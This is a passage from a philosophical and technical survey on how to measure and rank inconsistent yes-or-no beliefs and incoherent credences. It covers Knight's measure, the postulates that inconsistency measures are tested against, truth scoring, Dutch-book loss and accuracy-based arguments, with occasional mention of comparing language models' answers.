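Some of these disagreements come from different purposes. Straßer (2026), in *Recent Investigations into Inconsistency*, distinguishes measuring how little someone would have to change to repair a set from diagnosing how many things are wrong with it. Suppose a visitor believes p and not-p, then adds q and not-(p and q). This creates a second conflict, because p, q and not-(p and q) can't all be true. Deleting p removes both conflicts, so the minimum number of deletions is still one. Knight's measure doesn't change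 either, but the weighted count rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

Straßer, Badran Raddaoui and Said Jabbour propose a measure that draws on both purposes. It is the length of the longest series of deletions that ends in a consistent set and in which every deletion removes at least one more conflict. In the example, someone could delete q and then p, so the value is 2. The value is never lower than the fewest deletions needed to make the set consistent, or higher than the number of conflicts. However, the measure doesn't separate X from Y, since both have a value of 1.

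Other measures count the basic facts in dispute within the beliefs. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (Thimm, 2015) gives two lists whose ranking depends on what is counted. In restaurant terms, the first list contains "the food, service and location are all good" and "the food, service and location are all bad". The second contains "the food and service are good", "the service is good but the food is bad" and "the food is good but the service is bad". The first list looks worse if we count disputed facts, since it has three and the second has two. But the second looks worse if we count the consistent groups each list must be divided into, because it needs three groups rather than two. Knight's measure also ranks the second list as worse, giving it 1/3 and the first 1/2, where a lower value means more inconsistency.

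All of these measures are absolute, meaning they ignore how many beliefs a set contains. Parisi and Grant distinguish them from relative measures, which divide inconsistency by the size of the set. If one model makes 10,000 statements with five conflicts and another makes 50 statements with four, the first is worse by an absolute count, which seems wrong for most purposes. These measures are also hard to compute for large sets, because finding any of their values exactly is at least as hard as testing whether the set is consistent. Thimm therefore developed ways to approximate them by reading the statements one at a time.

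### Requirements that cannot all be met

Researchers have tried to choose among the measures by listing properties that a good one should have, which they call postulates. Thimm (2016), in *On the Compliance of Rationality Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, checked 15 measures against 18 postulates. These are among the most important:

- Consistency: consistent sets score 0 and all others score more than 0.
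- Monotony: adding a belief never lowers the score.
- Free-formula independence: removing a belief that is in no conflict leaves the score unchanged.
- Penalty: removing a belief that is in a conflict lowers the score.
- Normalization: every score is between 0 and 1.
- Super-additivity: if two sets have no beliefs in common, their union scores at least as much as the two scores added together.
- MI-normalization: a single conflict scores 1, whatever its size.
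- Almost consistency: the score of a single conflict approaches 0 as the number of beliefs in it grows.

No measure can satisfy all of these properties. MI-normalization gives a score of 1 to the visitor who believes p and not-p, and also to one who believes q and not-q. Super-additivity then requires a score of at least 2 for someone with all four beliefs, but normalization limits scores to 1. MI-normalization also directly contradicts almost consistency.

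The lottery supports almost consistency. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose when there are 1,000 tickets, but not when there are two. A count of conflicts gives both sets of beliefs a score of 1, which does not reflect this important difference. When the goal is to rank beliefs rather than to find faulty database entries, this is a good reason to prefer the weighted count or Knight's measure.

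Penalty is more doubtful. If the visitor who believes p, not-p, q and not-(p and q) gives up q, one conflict disappears, but repairing the set still takes one deletion. Whether the score should fall depends on whether it is meant to measure how much repair the set needs or how much conflict it contains.

Besnard (2014), in *Revisiting Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, also objects to free-formula independence. Suppose one doctor thinks that a patient has flu and a fever, and another thinks that the patient has a cold and no fever. A nurse adds that the patient doesn't have both flu and a cold. The doctors' reports already conflict over the fever, so the nurse's statement is in no minimal conflict, and under this postulate adding it can't change the measured inconsistency. But the diagnoses of flu and a cold were compatible until the nurse's statement ruled out having both. Besnard seems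 right that the three statements together are more inconsistent than the doctors' reports alone. Adding the nurse's statement raises a measure that counts disputed facts from one to two, but doesn't change the four measures in the table.

Besnard also proposes adjunction invariance, the postulate that replacing two beliefs with one that joins them by "and" does not change how inconsistent a set is. This would erase the difference between small and large conflicts. If the visitor with set Y joins p and q, the set becomes {p and q, not-(p and q)}, and a conflict among three beliefs becomes a conflict between two. The weighted count rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and Knight's measure falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the lottery, joining beliefs this way would turn 20 reasonable beliefs into the absurd belief that every ticket will lose, so a measure of people's beliefs should violate this postulate.

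Thimm found that no measure satisfies more than 12 of the 18 postulates. One measure that satisfies 12 gives every inconsistent set a score of 1 and every consistent set 0, so it can't rank inconsistent sets against each other. Counting satisfied postulates is therefore a poor way to choose a measure. Consistency is the only postulate that all 15 measures satisfy, and any two measures rank at least one pair of sets differently.

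### Adding truth to the ranking

The weighted count ranks Z first among the three belief sets about the museum, although Z is wrong about both the opening day and the café. A truth score that adds 1 point for each true belief and subtracts 2 for each false one ranks Z last. X scores 3 − 2 = 1, Y scores 2 − 2 = 0, and Z scores 1 − 4 = −3.

A combined score could subtract λ times the weighted count, with λ setting the price of inconsistency:

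- X scores 1 − λ/2.
- Y scores 0 − λ/3.
- Z scores −3.

X and Y are level when λ is 6, X and Z when it is 8, and Y and Z when it is 9. Between these points, the order is as follows:

| Price of inconsistency | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 6 | X | Y | Z |
| λ between 6 and 8 | Y | X | Z |
| λ between 8 and 9 | Y | Z | X |
| λ above 9 | Z | Y | X |

So each of the three sets can come first, and both X and Z can come last. The ranking also depends on how inconsistency is measured. If λ multiplies the plain number of conflicts instead, X and Y lose the same amount, so X stays one point ahead of Y and Y never comes first. Z overtakes Y when λ passes 3 and X when λ passes 4. The penalty for false beliefs also affects the ranking. If a false belief loses 9 points instead of 2, Z scores −17 and doesn't overtake Y until λ reaches 30.

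Logic doesn't determine λ. Arguably, λ should be 0 when the truth is known, because at least one belief in every conflict is false and has already lost points. A separate penalty for inconsistency is easier to justify if the beliefs will be used as premises. A guide who relies on X could tell one group to bring money for tickets and another that entry is free, while a guide who relies on Z would at least give every group the same wrong information. Whether that consistency makes Z better depends on how the beliefs will be used.

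Inconsistency shows the minimum number of false beliefs in a set, even when nobody knows which ones are false. True beliefs are all consistent with one another, so deleting every false belief would make the set consistent. The set must therefore contain at least as many false beliefs as the smallest number of deletions that would make it consistent. For example, if a model's answers can't be made consistent without deleting at least ten, then at least ten are false.

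This minimum can be far below the actual number of false beliefs. It is 1 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, while the actual numbers are 1, 1 and 2. X and Y scored 1 and 0, the highest scores their contradictions allow. Z could have scored 3 but scored −3. An evaluation based on inconsistency alone would detect the errors in X and Y but miss both errors in Z.

### Knight's measure and truth rewards

Knight's measure is more closely connected to truth rewards than the other measures are. Under the scoring from the earlier section, the best policy is to believe the statements whose probability is at least t = W/(R + W), where R is the gain from a true belief and W the loss from a false one. If someone with coherent credences follows this policy, their credences give each of their beliefs a probability of at least t. Knight's measure is the highest level that the probabilities of all the beliefs can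 reach together, so a belief set can be optimal at threshold t only if its Knight value is at least t.

The reverse also holds in a limited sense. If the Knight value is at least t, some coherent credences give every belief in the set a probability of at least t, and believing the whole set would be optimal for a person with those credences. Knight's measure therefore separates the inconsistent sets that a truth reward could favour on some possible evidence from those it never could.

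With R = 1 and W = 2, the threshold is 2/3. X has a Knight value of 1/2, so it can't be optimal, even though it has the highest actual score of the three. The pair r and not-r scores 1 − 2 = −1 whether or not the museum is free, so the visitor who holds X would gain a point by dropping both. Y has a Knight value of exactly 2/3, which just meets the threshold. If each of its beliefs has probability 2/3, its expected score is 0, the same as for having no beliefs. With a slightly lower penalty for errors, Y could be strictly better than having none.

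The 21 lottery beliefs have a Knight value of 20/21, or about 0.952. At least one of them must be false, so their probabilities add up to at most 20, and so they can't all be above 20/21. They all equal 20/21 when the 21 possible outcomes, a win for one of the 20 tickets or for none, are equally likely. The Knight value is above the threshold of 0.9, which is consistent with the earlier result that these beliefs get the best expected score.

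In a real lottery, one ticket is certain to win. Parisi and Grant describe a way to allow for such certainties by treating the rules of a database as beyond dispute and attributing any inconsistency only to the entries. If we treat "one ticket wins" as such a rule, the highest probability that the other 20 beliefs can all have is 19/20, or 0.95, which is the actual chance that any given ticket will lose.

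For a single conflict among n beliefs, the Knight value is 1 − 1/n, so it is at least t when n ≥ 1/(1 − t), the same minimum size as before. When conflicts overlap, Knight's measure is stricter. Suppose any two of four statements could be true together, but no three could. Every conflict then has three members, enough for a threshold of 0.6. But at most two of the four statements can be true, so their average probability is at most 1/2, and nobody with coherent credences could give all four 0.6.

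A high Knight value doesn't show that a set of beliefs is reasonable given the evidence someone actually has. If the draw were rigged so that ticket 7 had an even chance of winning, it would be unwise to believe that ticket 7 will lose, but the Knight value of the 21 beliefs would still be 20/21.

Rafiee Rad uses the measure to reason from inconsistent information. Suppose two sources disagree about whether a museum is free but agree that it has a café. In classical logic, their contradiction implies that the museum has no café. Rafiee Rad instead assigns probabilities to the statements so that only the conflicting ones become uncertain. The method first finds the highest probability that all the statements can share and identifies those that can't rise above it. It then raises the rest as far as possible and repeats the process. For X, this gives r and not-r a probability of 1/2 each, while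 p and q rise to 1. For Y, all three beliefs stay at 2/3. These probabilities are more informative than a single number because they show that the inconsistency affects two beliefs in X and every belief in Y.

### Comparisons that need no weights

One belief set gets a higher truth score than another for any positive R and W if it has more truths and no more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods and no fewer truths. Such sets can be ranked without choosing the weights. For example, X has three truths and one falsehood, Y has two truths and one falsehood, and Z has one truth and two falsehoods, so X ranks above Y, and Y ranks above Z.

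This gives only a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked. If one model gives 900 true answers and 100 false ones, and another gives 600 true and 50 false, the first gains 300R from its extra truths and loses 50W from its extra falsehoods. It is therefore better only if W is less than 6R. Researchers could report this break-even point instead of choosing a weight. Readers who think a false answer does ten times as much harm as a true one does good would then know to prefer the second model.

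Adding inconsistency as a third criterion makes the order much less complete. By the weighted count, Z is the least inconsistent set about the museum and X the most. This reverses their order on truth, so no pair can be ranked without weighting the criteria. If inconsistency is measured by the fewest deletions instead, X still ranks above Y, because the two are equally inconsistent and X has one more truth, but neither can be compared with Z.

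Removing a false belief leaves the truths alone, reduces the falsehoods and, by monotony, can't increase the inconsistency. The set {p, q, r} therefore ranks above X whatever the weights. Adding a true belief isn't guaranteed to improve a set. If the visitor with set Z learns that the museum opens on Mondays but keeps the old belief, the set gains both a truth and a contradiction, and whether it ranks higher than before depends on λ.

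### Degrees of fit among inconsistent statements

The previous section distinguished consistency from fit, which is how well statements support one another. It would be useful if measures of fit could also rank inconsistent sets, but most fail at this. Schippers and Siebel (2015), in *Inconsistency as a Touchstone for Coherence Measures*, test them on a robbery with six equally likely suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty. Three witnesses each name two suspects:

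| | First witness | Second witness | Third witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Case 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |

In both cases, the three statements can't all be true. But any two statements in case 1 could be true together, whereas no two in case 2 could be, so the statements in case 1 fit together better. Schippers and Siebel examined eleven measures of fit and Bovens and Hartmann's partial ranking, and only one of the twelve correctly ranked case 1 above case 2.

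One measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. It gives 0 for every inconsistent set, including both cases here. Many other measures average how strongly each statement supports the rest. They can't be calculated in case 2 because they use the probability that the first witness is right given that the other two are, and the other two can't both be right. Bovens and Hartmann's ranking applies only to consistent sets.

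The successful measure covers smaller groups of statements as well as the full set. For each group of two or more, it divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is, then averages the results. In case 1, any two statements name three suspects between them and have one in common, so each of the three pairs scores 1/3. The group of all three statements scores 0, so the average over the four groups is 1/4. In case 2, every group scores 0.

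All four inconsistency measures also rank case 1 as better. It has one conflict instead of three and needs one deletion instead of two, and its Knight value is 2/3 instead of 1/3. The expected truth reward, however, is the same in both cases. Each witness has a 1/3 chance of being right, so the expected number of true statements is 1. In case 1, two witnesses are right half of the time and none the other half, while in case 2 exactly one is always right.

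Schippers and Siebel try to repair the support-based measures by deciding how much support a contradiction gives or receives. Assigning the lowest possible support works best in their tests, but it implies that contradictory evidence counts as strongly as possible against every hypothesis. It seems more natural that such evidence has no bearing on any hypothesis. Treating contradictions as neutral avoids that implication, but then the statements in case 2 don't come out as highly incoherent on any measure, and adding a self-contradictory statement to a set can fail to make the set less coherent. Leaving out the undefined cases has this second problem too, for all but one of the support-based measures.

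Inconsistency and poor fit don't always increase together. Schippers (2014) reaches this conclusion in *Incoherence and Inconsistency* for two simple measures of inconsistency. For example, using the measure of fit that succeeded in the robbery test, someone who believes "the museum is free" and "the museum isn't free" has one conflict and a fit of 0. If they also believe a rewording of each statement, the number of conflicts rises to four, but the fit also rises, to 2/11 (about 0.18), because two of the eleven groups of beliefs now agree perfectly.

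Some measures even count certain inconsistent sets as fitting together well overall. Hughes, in *Epistemic inconsistency and categorical coherence*, thinks this can be acceptable, since an author's well-researched claims still support one another after the author admits that one of them must be wrong. The exception is a set containing a group of beliefs where at least half are false in any given possible situation. Such a set fails a requirement that Hughes takes from Easwaran and Fitelson, that some coherent credences give every belief in the set a probability above 1/2. This requirement is stricter than avoiding domination, and is equivalent to the set having a Knight value above 1/2. X contains such a group, r and not-r, but Y doesn't.

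### Closeness to the truth

Schippers and Siebel end with a problem for every measure of fit based on probabilities. A physicist has forgotten the voltage of a power source, which was a whole number from 1 to 50. One assistant remembers 1 volt, another 2 volts and a third 50 volts. The answers "1" and "2" contradict each other just as much as "1" and "50" do, but they seem to fit together much better. The four inconsistency measures also give the two pairs the same score. So does a truth score, because if the voltage was 1, the answers "2" and "50" are both false and lose the same number of points.

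Philosophers call closeness to the whole truth "truthlikeness", and a false theory can have more or less of it. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it keeps all of the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one. This resembles the partial order above, but it applies to everything that follows from a theory, not just to the statements that someone accepts.

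In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose theory A is false and has a true consequence T that theory B lacks. A also has some false consequence F, so it implies "T and F", which is false. B can't imply "T and F", because it would then imply T. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks. A similar argument shows that removing a falsehood always removes a truth. The definition also can't rank inconsistent sets against each other, because in classical logic they all have the same consequences. Comparing only the accepted statements avoids both problems.

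Later theories measure distance from the truth instead. A simple version averages the number of basic facts that are wrong in the situations a set allows. Z allows one situation, which is wrong about p and q, so its distance is 2. X and Y allow no situations, so their distance is undefined. One possible fix is to average the distances of a set's largest consistent parts. X has two such parts, {p, q, r} and {p, q, not-r}, with distances of 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. Y has three: {p, q}, {p, not-(p and q)} and {q, not-(p and q)}. If leaving r open counts as half an error, their distances are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the average is about 1.17. The order is then X, Y, Z, the same as for the truth score.

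Oddly, this repair makes contradicting oneself about the entry fee exactly as good as having no opinion about it, because someone who believes only p and q, with no view on r, also has a distance of 0.5. By contrast, the truth score makes the contradiction one point worse. *Two information measures for inconsistent sets* (2003) extends Knight's measure to quantify how much information a set carries, whether or not the set is consistent, but a set can carry a lot of information and still be mostly false.

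A simpler way to make closeness count is to score more statements. Suppose each assistant also takes a view on whether the voltage is at most 1, at most 2, and so on up to 49. If the voltage is really 1, the assistant who says 2 is wrong about only one of these statements, while the one who says 50 is wrong about all 49. The same list fixes the problem with contradictions. Someone who accepts the answers for 1 volt and also those for 2 volts must delete at least one answer to become consistent. For 1 and 50 volts, they must delete at least 49. In both cases, the minimum number of deletions equals the difference in volts.

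This works for credences too. The sum of the Brier penalties on the graded statements is a proper score because each penalty is proper, and it penalises distant errors more. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues, against Graham Oddie, that a proper score can reflect the value of closeness to the truth, so someone who cares only about the accuracy of credences can still care about closeness. Her argument concerns credences and doesn't by itself rank inconsistent yes-or-no beliefs, but the voltage example shows that a similar approach can.

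The drawback is that the ranking depends on which statements are on the list. Miller raised this objection against distance measures, and it also applies to truth scores. Let s be the true statement "the museum either has both a café and Monday opening or has neither". The set {not-p, s, r} is logically equivalent to Z, because not-p and s together imply not-q. But it contains two truths and one falsehood, so it scores 0 instead of −3 and ties with Y. No rule of logic makes q more basic than s. The practical way to compare two models is to fix a list of questions in advance, choosing ones whose answers matter to users, and ask both models the same questions. Even then, the ranking may not hold for a different list.

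## How can incoherent degrees of belief be ranked?

Two natural measures of incoherence are the distance from a set of credences to the nearest coherent set and the amount a bookmaker could be sure of winning from someone who bets according to those credences. Suitable versions of these measures give the same number. It is harder to say whether a lower number means better credences, because some ways of reducing incoherence are certain to improve accuracy, but others can make it much worse.

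### Distance and guaranteed loss

Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in a statement A and 0.6 in not-A. A bookmaker can sell them one ticket that pays $1 if A is true and another that pays $1 if A is false, for a total of $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 30 cents whatever happens.

For coherence, the sum of the two credences must fall by 0.3. Lowering each by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45. No coherent pair requires a smaller total change (0.30), largest single change (0.15) or sum of squared changes (0.045).

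The total change equals the loss on the $1 tickets. If a ticket's stake is what it pays when it wins, the stakes add up to $2, so the loss per dollar of stakes is 0.15, the same as the largest single change. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that both matches hold for any finite list of credences:

- If no stake can exceed $1, the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee equals the smallest total change that makes the credences coherent.
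- If the stakes must add up to $1, the largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest change that is enough when every credence may move by up to that amount.

Half of the second proof shows that no bookmaker can guarantee that the bettor loses more than 15 cents per dollar of stakes. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 differ from the bettor's by 0.15 each, so someone who held them would expect the bettor to lose at most 15 cents per dollar on any set of bets, and a certain loss can't be larger than the expected loss. The other half, that some set of bets reaches this limit, follows from a general theorem about linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints. The same method can calculate both measures, even for lists of thousands of credences.

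### How large the bets should be

Doubling every bet doubles the loss, although the credences are no worse than before. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets, which they measure in three ways. On a $1 ticket bought for 70 cents, the bettor could lose 70 cents, the bookmaker could lose 30 cents, and the stake is $1. For a set of bets, one can add up the sizes or take the largest. The credences of 0.7 and 0.6 then have six different scores:

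| Size of a bet | Loss divided by the sum | Loss divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor's possible loss | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Bookmaker's possible loss | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Stake | 0.15 | 0.30 |

This choice can also affect how people rank. Suppose one person has credence 0.01 in a statement that can't be true, and another has credence 0.99. Each is certain to lose whatever they pay for a ticket, so dividing by the bettor's possible loss gives both a score of 1. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 and 0.99, which is much more sensible.

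Dividing by the bookmaker's possible loss causes a different problem. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999), a bettor has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A bookmaker who sells the bettor $1 tickets on all three makes 50 cents. The possible losses on the individual tickets add up to $1.50, so the rate of profit is 1/3. Selling only the first two tickets makes at least 30 cents against possible losses of 70 cents, a rate of 3/7. The score is the higher rate, so it leaves out the third credence. If that credence rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the total would rise from 1.5 to 1.6, but the score would still be 3/7.

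### Isolated and widespread incoherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel similarly objects that the loss per dollar of stakes ignores how widespread the incoherence is. Suppose one person has credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A but is otherwise coherent, while another makes the same mistake about ten unrelated statements. A bookmaker can win 30 cents on $2 of stakes from the first person and $3 on $20 of stakes from the second. Both therefore lose 15 cents per dollar of stakes, and the second person's score would not improve if they corrected nine of the ten mistakes. Limiting each stake to $1 and not dividing by the total stakes gives scores of 0.30 and 3.00, which reflect the difference.

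Knight's measure for yes-or-no beliefs has the same weakness because it is directly related to the loss per dollar of stakes. De Bona and Finger show that if we treat each belief as a credence of 1, this loss is 1 minus the Knight value. Bets on the 21 beliefs about the 20-ticket lottery cost $21 and return $20, so the loss is 1/21 of the stakes and the Knight value is 20/21.

The Dutch-book penalty that Andrews proposes for training language models is also a loss per dollar of stakes. If developers calculated it over all of a model's answers at once, fixing any conflict except the worst would not reduce the penalty.

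Staffel's measure originally required every stake to be exactly $1, so it failed to detect some incoherent credences. Suppose that exactly two of three friends will come to a party unless the host cancels it, in which case none will. Someone has credence 0.26 that the host will cancel and 0.5 that each friend will come. The expected number of guests should be 2 × 0.74, or 1.48, but the three credences about the friends add up to 1.5. To exploit this, a bookmaker must sell a $2 ticket on cancellation and a $1 ticket on each friend. The tickets cost $2.02 in total and always pay $2. No combination of $1 bets guarantees the bookmaker a profit. De Bona and Finger fix this by allowing any stake up to $1.

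The corrected measure is a good default for ranking people or models by how incoherent they are overall, as long as they all answer the same questions.

Incoherent credences are also harder to divide into separate conflicts than yes-or-no beliefs are. Suppose someone has these credences about a museum:

- It opens on Mondays and has a café: 0.51.
- It opens on Mondays and has no café: 0.50.
- It opens on Mondays: 0.80.

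The first two credences add up to more than 1, so they conflict. The third is compatible with either one alone, so it belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset. It still affects how much the credences need to change, because the first two should add up to it. The total change needed is 0.21, compared with 0.01 if the third is ignored.

If the first credence were 0.50 instead of 0.51, the first two would no longer conflict by themselves, but all three together would still need a total change of 0.20 to become coherent. A measure that ignored the third credence in the original case would jump from 0.01 to 0.20 when one credence changed by 0.01. De Bona and Finger prove that no measure can give 0 only to coherent credences, ignore every credence outside the minimal conflicts, and also vary smoothly. They give up the second requirement and allow a measure to ignore a credence only if no minimal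 repair would change it.

### When less incoherence guarantees more accuracy

*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) connects incoherence to accuracy by using a distance based on the accuracy score. The distance from coherent credences to incoherent ones is the extra penalty that someone with the coherent credences would expect from switching to the incoherent ones. For the squared-error penalty, this distance is the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.045 for credences of 0.7 and 0.6.

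Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the penalty from 0.45 to 0.405 if A is true, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if A is false. The improvement is 0.045 either way. Moving halfway, to 0.625 and 0.525, gives three-quarters of that improvement, so even people who never become fully coherent can benefit.

Their theorem covers accuracy scores that are continuous, proper and convex, and that add up the penalties for individual statements. A score is convex if the penalty for the average of two credences is never more than the average of their penalties. If any incoherent credences move in a straight line toward the nearest coherent ones, as measured by the distance that matches the score, every step reduces both their incoherence and their penalty, whichever statements are true.

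The theorem doesn't say that less incoherent credences are always more accurate, and often they aren't:

| Credences in A and not-A | Incoherence (squared changes) | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.065 | 1.465 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

If A is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 has a penalty of 1.62, more than three times the penalty for the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.6. In their abstract, De Bona and Staffel describe the preferences for accuracy and coherence as "compatible, although not equivalent".

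The guarantee also depends on using the right measure of distance. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 changes the original credences by a total of 0.30, as does moving to 0.55 and 0.45. Both moves also protect the person from a Dutch book. But moving to 0.7 and 0.3 would raise the squared-error penalty from 0.65 to 0.98 if A is false. Moving towards 0.55 and 0.45 reduces exposure to Dutch books and guarantees a gain in accuracy.

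### Passing up guaranteed accuracy

The theorem ranks degrees of belief of 0.7 and 0.6 below any others on the line from them to 0.55 and 0.45, but it doesn't compare them with 0.95 and 0.25. Most pairs of people or models will not have degrees of belief on one such line, so to rank them by incoherence, we need some other reason to think that less incoherence is better.

One possible reason is that the matching distance is also the largest improvement in accuracy that any alternative could guarantee. Someone with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 expects a penalty of 0.495 for their own credences and 0.54 for credences of 0.7 and 0.6, a difference of 0.045. If some alternative beat 0.7 and 0.6 by more than 0.045 in both cases, this person would expect its penalty to be below 0.495. But under a proper score, nobody with coherent credences expects any others to do better than their own. So no alternative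 can guarantee an improvement of more than 0.045, and switching to 0.55 and 0.45 guarantees exactly that much.

Ranking credences by incoherence is therefore the same as ranking them by how much guaranteed accuracy a person passes up. One might think that passing up more is worse, as it seems to be with money. Suppose someone can choose one of four bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
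| Bet 1 | $10 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $100 | $90 |
| Bet 3 | $0 | $200 |
| Bet 4 | $1 | $201 |

Anyone who chooses bet 1 gives up a guaranteed $90, because bet 2 always pays $90 more. Anyone who chooses bet 3 gives up only a guaranteed $1. Choosing bet 1 seems more foolish than choosing bet 3, even though bet 1 pays more if the coin lands heads.

This intuition is weaker if the person knows that the coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. Bet 1 then pays $9.90 on average and bet 3 pays $2. Someone who chooses bet 1 still passes up more guaranteed money, but can expect to end up with more than someone who chooses bet 3. There is no conclusive argument for or against the principle that passing up less guaranteed accuracy is better. At most, the principle seems to identify one respect in which credences can be better, and evidence about the actual question can outweigh it.

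### Evidence and action

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes a case where the evidence matters. Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, but his credence is 0.2 in both heads and tails. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in each, would lower his penalty from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, but his evidence supports 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails.

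Suppose Joshua goes halfway towards one of these targets:

| | Heads | Tails | Loss per dollar of stakes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 |
| Halfway to 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

Both moves reduce his incoherence by the same amount, whether it is measured by squared distance or by Dutch-book loss. The second has a much lower expected penalty, although it does worse if the coin lands heads. Joyce comments that showing one option to be worse than another doesn't recommend the better one, which may still be bad.

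This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees only that moving to the nearest coherent credences is an improvement, not that it is the best one. Staffel suggests this move for people with no other relevant information, and says that her theory evaluates credences and doesn't give general advice about how to change them.

Konek mainly objects that Dutch-book loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. Suppose Joshua must choose between two options. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If Joshua acts on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses the second. If he raises that credence to 0.5 to become coherent, he switches to the first, which is worse.

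Joshua's credence of 0.2 in tails would already lead him to the worse option, and raising it to 0.5 wouldn't help, because his choice would change only if it passed 2/3. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 can therefore only do harm in this decision. Konek also points out that credences of 0.2 and 0.794, though slightly incoherent, can be expected to guide Joshua at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on the coin.

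Konek proposes measuring how well a credence guides decisions by the average loss from acting on it across many possible decisions. Suppose someone with credence x in a statement is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, at a random price between $0 and $1, and buys it if the price is below x. If the statement is true, they miss a profit whenever the price is above x, which costs them (1 − x)²/2 on average. If it is false, they lose the price whenever it is below x, which costs them x²/2 on average. Each amount is half the corresponding squared-error penalty.

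Konek proves that averages of this kind are proper scores under fairly weak assumptions. Different scores reflect different views about which decisions a person is likely to face. A proper score can therefore measure both accuracy and usefulness, and measuring usefulness does not require Dutch-book loss.

If the scores for accuracy and guidance are similar enough, there is always a small move towards coherence that is guaranteed to improve both. Using the same score for both meets this condition automatically. But two familiar proper scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, are too different. From credences of 0.9 and 0.2, no single move is guaranteed to improve both. Konek proves the guarantee only for credences in one statement and its negation, and leaves open why the two scores should be similar in general. The argument has the advantage of not requiring the scores to be convex, an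 assumption some philosophers dispute.

### Whether luck can change the ranking

A forecaster who gives a 0.7 probability of rain on a November day in Seattle isn't irrational just because the day turns out dry. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* applies the same idea to comparing how rational two people are. If both respond properly to the same evidence, the evidence they happen to get shouldn't change which of them is more rational.

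Babic describes two people with opinions about θ, the unknown chance that a coin lands tails. Each person's credences form a curve over the possible values of θ, from 0 to 1, and are coherent only if the area under the curve is 1. After a toss, each person multiplies their curve by θ if the coin landed tails and by 1 − θ if it landed heads. Bayes' theorem requires the same multiplication, usually followed by rescaling the curve to an area of 1. Babic leaves out the rescaling, with these results:

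| | Curve at first | Area at first | Area after tails | Area after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/(1 − θ) | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Second person | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The second person starts out less incoherent than the first and remains so if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first person is coherent and the second isn't, so the ranking reverses.

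The example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on leaving out the rescaling. Without rescaling, even someone who starts with a coherent flat curve would have an area of 1/2 after either result. Babic replies that rescaling is harmless for people interested only in full coherence, but would erase the incoherence that a graded measure is supposed to record. If rescaling is allowed, only whether a curve can be rescaled matters, not how far its area is from 1.

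Another option is to rescale each curve to the area it had before the toss. The second person's area would stay at 3.14, and people with finite areas would keep their ranking on any measure that depends only on the area. This doesn't work for the first person, whose area is infinite, and Babic notes that statisticians often use such curves. The problem doesn't arise for a finite list of credences, such as a model's answers to a set of questions, because its total can't be infinite.

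The example does show that a graded measure of incoherence needs an account of how incoherent people should learn. In *Updating incoherent credences* (2021; abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page), De Bona and Staffel point out that the standard updating rule isn't defined for incoherent credences, and they extend a Dutch-book argument to plans for updating them.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

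People can also learn by thinking, without new evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage asked how to represent the uncertainty of someone who has not yet done a calculation. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose using degrees of incoherence as a guide.

Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. These credences seem reasonable, but they are incoherent because mathematics allows only one answer. The only coherent credences are 1 in the right digit and 0 in the others. If we measure incoherence by adding up the squares of the changes needed to reach those credences, this person scores 0.9. Someone certain of a wrong digit scores 2, and someone certain of the right digit after a lucky guess scores 0.

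In such cases, the nearest coherent credences are the truth, so the degree of incoherence equals the inaccuracy, and nobody can calculate it without first finding the answer. A test of coherence that doesn't rely on known answers must therefore treat all ten digits as possible and check only that the credences in them add up to 1.

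## Which belief should be given up when beliefs conflict?

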